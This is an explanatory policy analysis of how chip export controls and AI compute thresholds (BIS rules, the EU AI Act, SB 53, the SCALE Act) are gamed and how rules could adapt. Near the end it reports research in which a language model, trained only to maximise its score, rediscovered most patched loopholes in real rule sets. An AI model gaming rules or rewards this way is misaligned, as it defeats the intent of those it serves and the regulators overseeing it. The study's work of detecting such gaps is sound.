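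In January 2025 President Trump tried to limit new regulation by ordering agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. BIS noted that its January 2026 rule was exempt because its main benefit was to national security.

### Loopholes or policy?

BIS added 23 limits after the first rule. By this count, slightly over half came from policy changes, nine in the Diffusion Rule and three in the rule on H200 sales. The other eleven closed gaps that companies had used or that BIS expected them to use.

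Policy produced the biggest swings, but most of the lasting growth came from closing loopholes. Of the 23 limits added, 14 remain after repeals, and 11 of those closed loopholes.

These shares depend on how one classifies each provision. The December 2024 memory limits count as patches here, but they also extended the controls to a new product. If they count as policy instead, patches account for 9 of the 14 surviving limits. BIS's stated reasons don't settle such cases. It described the foundry rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures, but issued it three months after TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei processor.

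The result is different when measured in pages. The Diffusion Rule and the H200 rule account for only about a sixth of the pages published after October 2022, because patches need long explanations and lead to corrections. Page count is the weaker measure, but it shows where BIS's drafters spent their effort.

BIS removed ten limits in four years. It removed nine because a new administration disliked the policy behind them. It dropped the tenth, the interconnect limit, after Nvidia had designed two chips to get around it.

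## Ways to build rules that adapt

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its chip limits by writing a new rule each time, usually without taking comments first. Legislators and scholars have proposed several ways to keep AI rules current with less rewriting. Most have precedents in tax or banking. A few are already in AI law, though hardly anyone has used them yet.

### Letting officials change the number

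*Article 51* lets the European Commission amend the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts without the full legislative process. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. If neither objects, the new number becomes law.

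The Commission does not appear to have used this power. Using it is difficult partly because technical change gives reasons to move the threshold in both directions. Raising it would keep the duties from falling on ordinary models as training runs grow, but lowering it would cover small models that better algorithms have made more capable. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also offset only about twenty months of growth if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, and the objection period could take up six of those months.

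*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81. These totals could be too low because the data leave out many less prominent models, but they also include models that nobody will sell in the EU.

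California gave its officials less power. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure. The first report under SB 53 is due by 1 January 2027, so this mechanism is untested too. One advantage over the European arrangement is that an official body will regularly tell legislators whether the compute figure is out of date.

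### Limits that move by themselves

A rule can also tie its limit to something that changes outside the rule. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted any model weaker than the best published model, which anyone could download. As published models improved, the exemption would have widened without an amendment. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* suggested that comparing a secret model with a published one could be difficult.

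A more serious problem was that BIS's explanation compared how powerful models were, while the legal text compared the operations used to train them. The text exempted a model trained with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train one as capable as the best published model. A week after the rule took effect, DeepSeek published R1, a strong reasoning model that had probably taken around 3 × 10^24 operations to train. If that was the number needed, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations got no exemption, even if it was weaker than R1. The self-adjusting limit would have failed when somebody published a strong model trained with few operations, which is when controlling weaker models makes least sense. BIS stopped enforcing the rule before anyone had to settle the question.

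Kumar and Manning tested a different moving limit for models, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, which even the EU's small evaluation team could probably handle. But suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP this year and 4 × 10^27 next year. The threshold rises from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt from duties that would have applied a year earlier. If the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, larger models do not make it any safer. Developers also often keep the size of their largest runs secret, so the regulator might not know its own threshold.

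For chips, John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, proposed a moving limit in an August 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which he chairs and which studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He wanted the limit to depend on what China can make, and not on what American companies sell at home. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), which he introduced in April, would put the idea into law as follows:

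1. The Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of AI chips, including processing power, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.
2. Every year they identify the best chip that adversaries' companies design and make in China in large numbers. A chip counts only if its production could meet at least 25% of those companies' demand.
3. The Commerce Department refuses licences for any American chip that performs more than 10% better than that chip. Sellers still need a licence for weaker ones.
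4. If no Chinese chip meets the 25% test, the department refuses all applications.

Suppose the best qualifying Chinese chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000 and a memory bandwidth of 3,200 GB/s.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying Chinese chip | 12,000 | 3,200 |
| Limit for American chips (110%) | 13,200 | 3,520 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |

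The bill does not make clear whether a chip must pass every measure. If it must, the department would refuse both Nvidia chips. The H20 would fail on memory alone, which the 2023 rule did not limit. Nvidia would also have had to redesign the chip each time the limit changed.

The 25% test also creates a sharp cutoff. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, which is 25% of 800,000. American companies could apply to sell chips slightly better than Huawei's if officials estimated Chinese demand at 790,000 chips, but could sell nothing if the estimate were 810,000. Officials could keep part of the evidence for such estimates in a classified annex, so companies might not be able to check which side of the cutoff they were on.

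The bill also caps adversaries' total AI hardware. The department would presume denial of any sale that took that total above 5% of the amount in the United States, counting chips that adversaries rent abroad. The letter had suggested 10%. A cap like this would have covered Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia long before BIS wrote its 132-page rule about them. But the bill treats a company as Chinese if Chinese owners hold more than 10% of it, so exporters would have to learn a third ownership test, alongside the ultimate-parent test and the suspended 50% rule.

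The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), presents the limit as a predictable standard that lets American companies compete where it is safe. Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously* (2025) reported that a technology group had praised the original idea, while security advocates repeated their calls for a strict ban. The advocates doubted that the United States could keep China dependent on American chips when China was trying hard to avoid it. That is a good objection to the policy, but it would apply equally to a fixed limit set at the same level.

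### An anti-avoidance standard for compute

Companies can still aim just below a compute threshold that changes over time. An anti-avoidance standard like the one in tax law could let a regulator treat a model as above the threshold if its developer kept the compute count down mainly to avoid the duties and had no good technical or commercial reason for the method.

A company might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, sell the model to a sister company for a nominal price, and have the sister company finish the training. This arrangement would fail the test because the sale serves no purpose except avoiding the threshold. A small model distilled from a larger one would normally pass, since small models are cheaper to run and developers distil them anyway. DeepSeek's R1 would also pass, because nothing suggests that its developers chose their methods with European law in mind. The standard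 would therefore catch artificial arrangements but allow most of the techniques on Pistillo and Villalobos's list, such as extra inference and fine-tuning, which are useful whether or not a threshold exists.

A standard is harder to write for chips. Designing a product to comply with the limits is not abusive in itself, since BIS published them so that companies would know what they could sell. Nvidia designed the A800 and the H20 to fit under the limits, so both would fail a test based on purpose alone. A standard for chips would instead have to depend on whether the product defeats the aim of the rule. The A800 would fail, because it could train large models nearly as well as the chip it replaced, while a graphics card slowed enough to be useless for training would pass.

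Governments already have parts of such a standard. BIS can require a licence for a particular product by letter, and the Commission can designate a model below its threshold. Neither power depends on the company's motives, so both are easier to use, but companies have less idea what will trigger them. Governments could borrow two safeguards from tax law, an independent panel like Britain's and advance rulings on transactions, which tax authorities in many countries give. To question an arrangement, a regulator would also need to know about models below the threshold. Developers could report any run above, say, a third of the threshold, much as American taxpayers have to disclose suspicious transactions.

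### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper that duties should apply to large AI developers rather than to individual models. The duties could cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, such as $1 billion. The two thought much of the risk came from how a company operates, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally. Reasoning models had also weakened the link between a model's training compute and its abilities.

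Regulating companies rather than individual models would make most of the accounting in the EU guidelines unnecessary. If the law covers OpenAI as a company, it doesn't matter whether OpenAI counts the compute of a teacher model, or how much training it does after the main run. The law would also cover research models that a company never releases, like the one involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

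Bank supervisors have long worked this way, and SB 53 does so in part through its revenue test. Banks held back their growth to stay below the Dodd-Frank thresholds, but an AI developer would lose much more by holding its research spending below $1 billion while competitors spent several times as much. Bunching below the threshold should therefore be less of a problem near the frontier.

A test based on company spending can miss a capable model from a small developer. DeepSeek certainly spent much more on research than the $5.6 million it reported for training V3, but outsiders cannot tell whether the total reached $1 billion. Companies would also dispute what counts as spending. Meta spends large sums on AI that chooses advertisements, and a rule about dangerous models should probably not count that money. Joint ventures and contractors would raise the same ownership questions that BIS has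 struggled with since 2023.

### Principles with active supervision

Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments start with broad principles and move towards detailed rules as knowledge improves. A principle might require developers to make their most advanced models safe and secure, while a rule might require a particular test for dangerous abilities, carried out in a set way. They worried that early detailed rules would fix practices in law before anyone knew whether they worked. Their proposal depends on regulators closely overseeing how each company applies the principles, and on governments quickly building up the staff to do so.

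The EU comes closest to this. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks but doesn't specify how, and the Commission can now check whether they comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, its evaluation unit is small and has to understand the work of some of the richest companies in the world.

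Before the 2008 crisis, Britain's financial regulator promoted its principles-based approach as modern and flexible, but it did not supervise companies closely. After the bank Northern Rock collapsed, the regulator's internal review found serious failures in how it had supervised the bank. Detailed rules would not necessarily have saved Northern Rock, but principles do little if nobody checks how companies interpret them.

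Principles would have helped with the flattering benchmarks that Yew and colleagues describe. A supervisor who doubts a developer's choice of tests can ask for different ones without needing a legal definition of a good test. Principles would have worked less well for chips. If BIS had forbidden sales of chips that would materially help China train advanced models, the A800 would have been illegal, but every seller of a fast processor would have had to guess what "materially" meant. Some companies stopped exporting out of caution even when the rules had exact numbers.

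### Expiry dates and scheduled clean-ups

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen coined the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which officials commit in advance to gathering evidence and revising a rule. In 2010 they found few American examples in health, safety and environmental regulation. A leading example is the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its pollution limits every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it took three years to change its limit for fine particles. Requiring regular reviews does little good if each one is slow.

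An expiry date is stricter, because the rule lapses unless officials renew it. Most Australian regulations lapse after about ten years, and the government can align the expiry dates of related ones so that officials review them together. This helps because, as Ruhl and Salzman argued, officials who review one rule at a time miss the connections between rules.

The Diffusion Rule shows both the appeal and the danger of automatic expiry. If it had expired after a year, in January 2026, exporters would have spent ten fewer months dealing with a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. But BIS had moved the licence requirement for Chinese subsidiaries buying the most strictly controlled class of chips into that rule, so expiry would have deleted the requirement too. Before a rule lapses, officials have to work out which requirements depend on it, and an expiry date is supposed to force them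 to do this.

Expiry dates also give lobbyists a regular chance to ask for further concessions. For example, a temporary American tax exemption for payments between foreign subsidiaries eventually became permanent.

Consolidation, in which officials rewrite several overlapping rules as one, carries less risk of losing something by accident, but it still takes work. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), whose stated aim was to simplify the application of the AI Act, amended three EU regulations. One change lets officials limit duties that duplicate those in product-safety law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Commission must adopt further delegated acts by 2 August 2027 to put this change into effect. Companies will have to read those acts to find out which duties no longer apply to them.

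BIS could republish its chip controls every year as a single text that includes its guidance. Doing so would probably have revealed that the foundry rule lacked a transistor limit for 2028, and exporters in 2025 would have been able to see what had happened to the rule on subsidiaries. The agency would need to find staff for this, and the people best able to do the work are also writing the new rules.

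### A crude second measure

The leverage ratio limits what banks can gain by gaming their risk weights. AI rules have often used two measures as well, but the 2022 chip rule and SB 1047 covered only products that exceeded both, which made avoidance easier. With a backstop, either measure alone is enough to trigger the rule.

For models, the second measure could be the number of users. The AI Act already presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users there. But this is only one of the criteria the Commission weighs when deciding whether to put a model in the systemic-risk class, so reaching that number does not qualify a model automatically. If it did, R1 could have come under the rules soon after release, despite its low training compute. User counts would not help with models that a company uses only internally, so a measure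 of company spending would work better for those.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the Basel approach more directly, proposing a voluntary pilot for models that developers use internally. One of the pilot's measures multiplies a model's training compute by two fractions, one for how independently the model can act and one for how widely its developer has deployed it. A model trained with 10^26 operations that scores 0.5 and 0.2 would count as 10^25. Higher scores would bring more testing, outside audits and tighter limits on what the model can access.

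Because the duties rise gradually, a developer gains little by cutting a training run's compute by 2%. Under the EU threshold, the same cut could move a model from 1.01 × 10^25 to 0.99 × 10^25 and remove its systemic-risk duties. Mehta also wants officials to review the reporting requirements at least once a year, and to tighten controls immediately if a model shows a dangerous ability in tests.

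But his fractions are estimates, like the default rates banks calculated under Basel II. If the developer persuades the regulator that its model scores 0.25 for independence instead of 0.5, the total halves. Mehta sets a small minimum for the deployment score so that a powerful model in isolation never counts as harmless. A floor on the whole result, like the one Basel adopted in 2017, would limit the combined effect of all the fractions. If a model always counted for at least 40% of its actual training compute, the model in the example would count as 4 × 10^25 whatever its developer argued about the fractions.

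### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

Experiments on real regulation are rare, so some researchers want governments to simulate rules before adopting them. Paz (2025) makes this case for AI in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, arguing without data that companies adapt to risk categories and often move harm elsewhere instead of reducing it. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates how firms respond to different kinds of rule, though not for AI in particular.

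Each run has 80 firms and lasts 240 periods. In every period, each firm chooses among seven kinds of behaviour, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. Staying close to the legal limit costs the firm less and harms consumers more. Firms repeat what has paid off before and copy profitable competitors. He ran each of five regimes 30 times and measured how many firms ended up clustered just inside the limit.

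| Regime | Share of firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm | Amount of rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Precise rule, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Precise rule, ordinary updating | 0.409 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Precise rule, regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.382 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Precise rule, designed against gaming | 0.380 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

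Ordinary updating, in which the regulator adjusted the limit and its audits after seeing harm or clustering, cut harm by only 4% and left clustering almost unchanged, as firms moved to the new limit. In the design meant to counter gaming, the regulator randomly varied which firms near the limit got extra attention and could step in when there were signs of harm, even if a firm was within the rules. In matched runs, this design cut harm by 0.025, or about 12%, and clustering by 0.032, without needing more audits.

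Nearly all of the reduction in harm came from the second feature, the response to harm. When He removed this response, the harm figure rose back to 0.197, but removing the random element raised it only to 0.179. The benefit therefore depends on a regulator that can see harm, even imperfectly, soon after it happens. SB 53's incident reports might give California similar information about AI models. BIS has much less information, because it cannot easily observe what a Chinese laboratory does with its chips.

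All these numbers come from assumptions, including the costs and harms of each behaviour, which he chose himself and did not estimate from any industry. The simulation leaves out courts, lobbying, political delay and firms' lawyers. Harm is low under the vague rule partly because he assumed that precise rules are easier to search for gaps and that profitable tricks spread faster under them. When he widened the definition of "just inside the limit", the drop in clustering disappeared. The simulation shows that updating a number can fail to stop gaming, but not how often this happens in practice.

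### Language models that find loopholes

Companies and regulators can now also use AI to search a rule for gaps. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real sets of rules, from finance to airline tickets, that had later been changed to close loopholes. They removed the fixes and trained a language model to get the best score it could under the original rules. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of those the fixes had closed.

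The model probably recalled some of these loopholes, since it may have read about well-known ones during its original training. Without further training, the same model already found 54% when sampled many times. Another AI model simulated each strategy's results and judged the matches, though it agreed with human judgements in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The trained model was a fairly small open one, so the leading systems of late 2026 would probably find more.

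The researchers also had AI write a patch after each success. In longer tests, the model was still finding loopholes after 100 rounds, because many patches blocked the wording of a trick but not the method behind it. Runaway complexity starts when a regulator patches this way, adding a clause each time and gaining little protection.

Earlier work concentrated on tax. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) found that a language model devised an apparently new tax strategy, and they hoped that tax agencies would use such models to find strategies before wealthy taxpayers' advisers do. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that public bodies could use to test every new law, although language models were still not good enough at translating legal text into formal rules. In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection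 of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025), researchers used language models for the translation and an ordinary logic program to look for contradictions in the American tax code. The combination was more reliable than language models alone.

Drafters would gain most from catching their own mistakes. Logic programs can check a draft for contradictions like the one in the foundry rule's licensing table. This could take only hours, so an agency that skips public comment to save time would have little excuse for not running the check.

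The advantage is less clear when companies avoid a rule deliberately. Drafters can test a rule before anyone else sees it, but they have to find every important gap, while a company needs only one and can keep looking for years. Cheaper searching also makes avoidance affordable for smaller companies, and in Kane's example a fall in the cost of avoidance helped to defeat a ban. The regulated companies in this field also build the best search tools, so a regulator may have to rent its tools from the companies whose loopholes it wants to close.

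The main problem with the chip rules, however, was acting on gaps rather than finding them. BIS took three years to act on the cloud route, which CSET had pointed out immediately. Better tools might have helped drafters avoid some of the errors in the text, but they would still have had to decide whether to restrict renting.

### What adaptable rules cost

Flexible rules are harder to plan around. Bertuzzi described the EU threshold as an early test of whether the AI Act can keep up with the market and still be predictable. A developer may decide on a training run a year before it finishes, and a threshold that falls in the meantime could impose duties it had not budgeted for. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by applying the threshold in force when the run started. Similar advice on random audits comes from He, who thinks regulators should choose whom to inspect at random, but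 keep the legal limit public and give companies reasons and a way to appeal.

Rules that adapt also need staff to update them. The SCALE Act would require the Commerce Department to publish its first measures within 180 days, assess adversaries' chips after every update and reset the limit at least once a year. BIS took more than ten months to work through comments on its 2023 rules. If it missed an annual deadline, companies would again face an outdated limit, and BIS would have failed to meet a legal duty. Updating too often also causes problems. The simulated regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm more than ordinary updating did, but it changed its rules almost 13 times as much.

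Small technical changes attract less public attention than new laws, so they are a good target for lobbying. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold partly to spare their own companies. The SCALE Act would let its limit rise each year but allow a cut only if the Commerce Secretary told Congress in writing about a specific security threat. Chipmakers would benefit from this if China's production fell. Even mature systems change with politics. Mehta notes that American officials tightened the process for designating financial companies as systemically important in 2023 and proposed to loosen part of it in 2026.

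Courts limit how far legislators can hand over this work. EU law allows delegated acts to change only the "non-essential" parts of a statute. Under the AI Act, a delegated act can clearly move the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, but it might not be able to replace compute with a different basis for regulation. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear statute means instead of deferring to the agency, so an agency needs clear authority from the legislature to update a threshold. Congress exempted BIS's export rules from the usual requirements for public comment and from most court review. BIS can therefore adapt faster than almost any other American regulator, but companies have fewer ways to challenge its mistakes.

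The SCALE Act would let the Commerce Secretary change the measures after two years, but a written objection from a single congressional committee would block a change to an existing measure. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn an official's decision without passing a new law, which the president can veto. A court would probably strike down the committee's power, and would then have to decide whether the Secretary could keep updating the measures without it.
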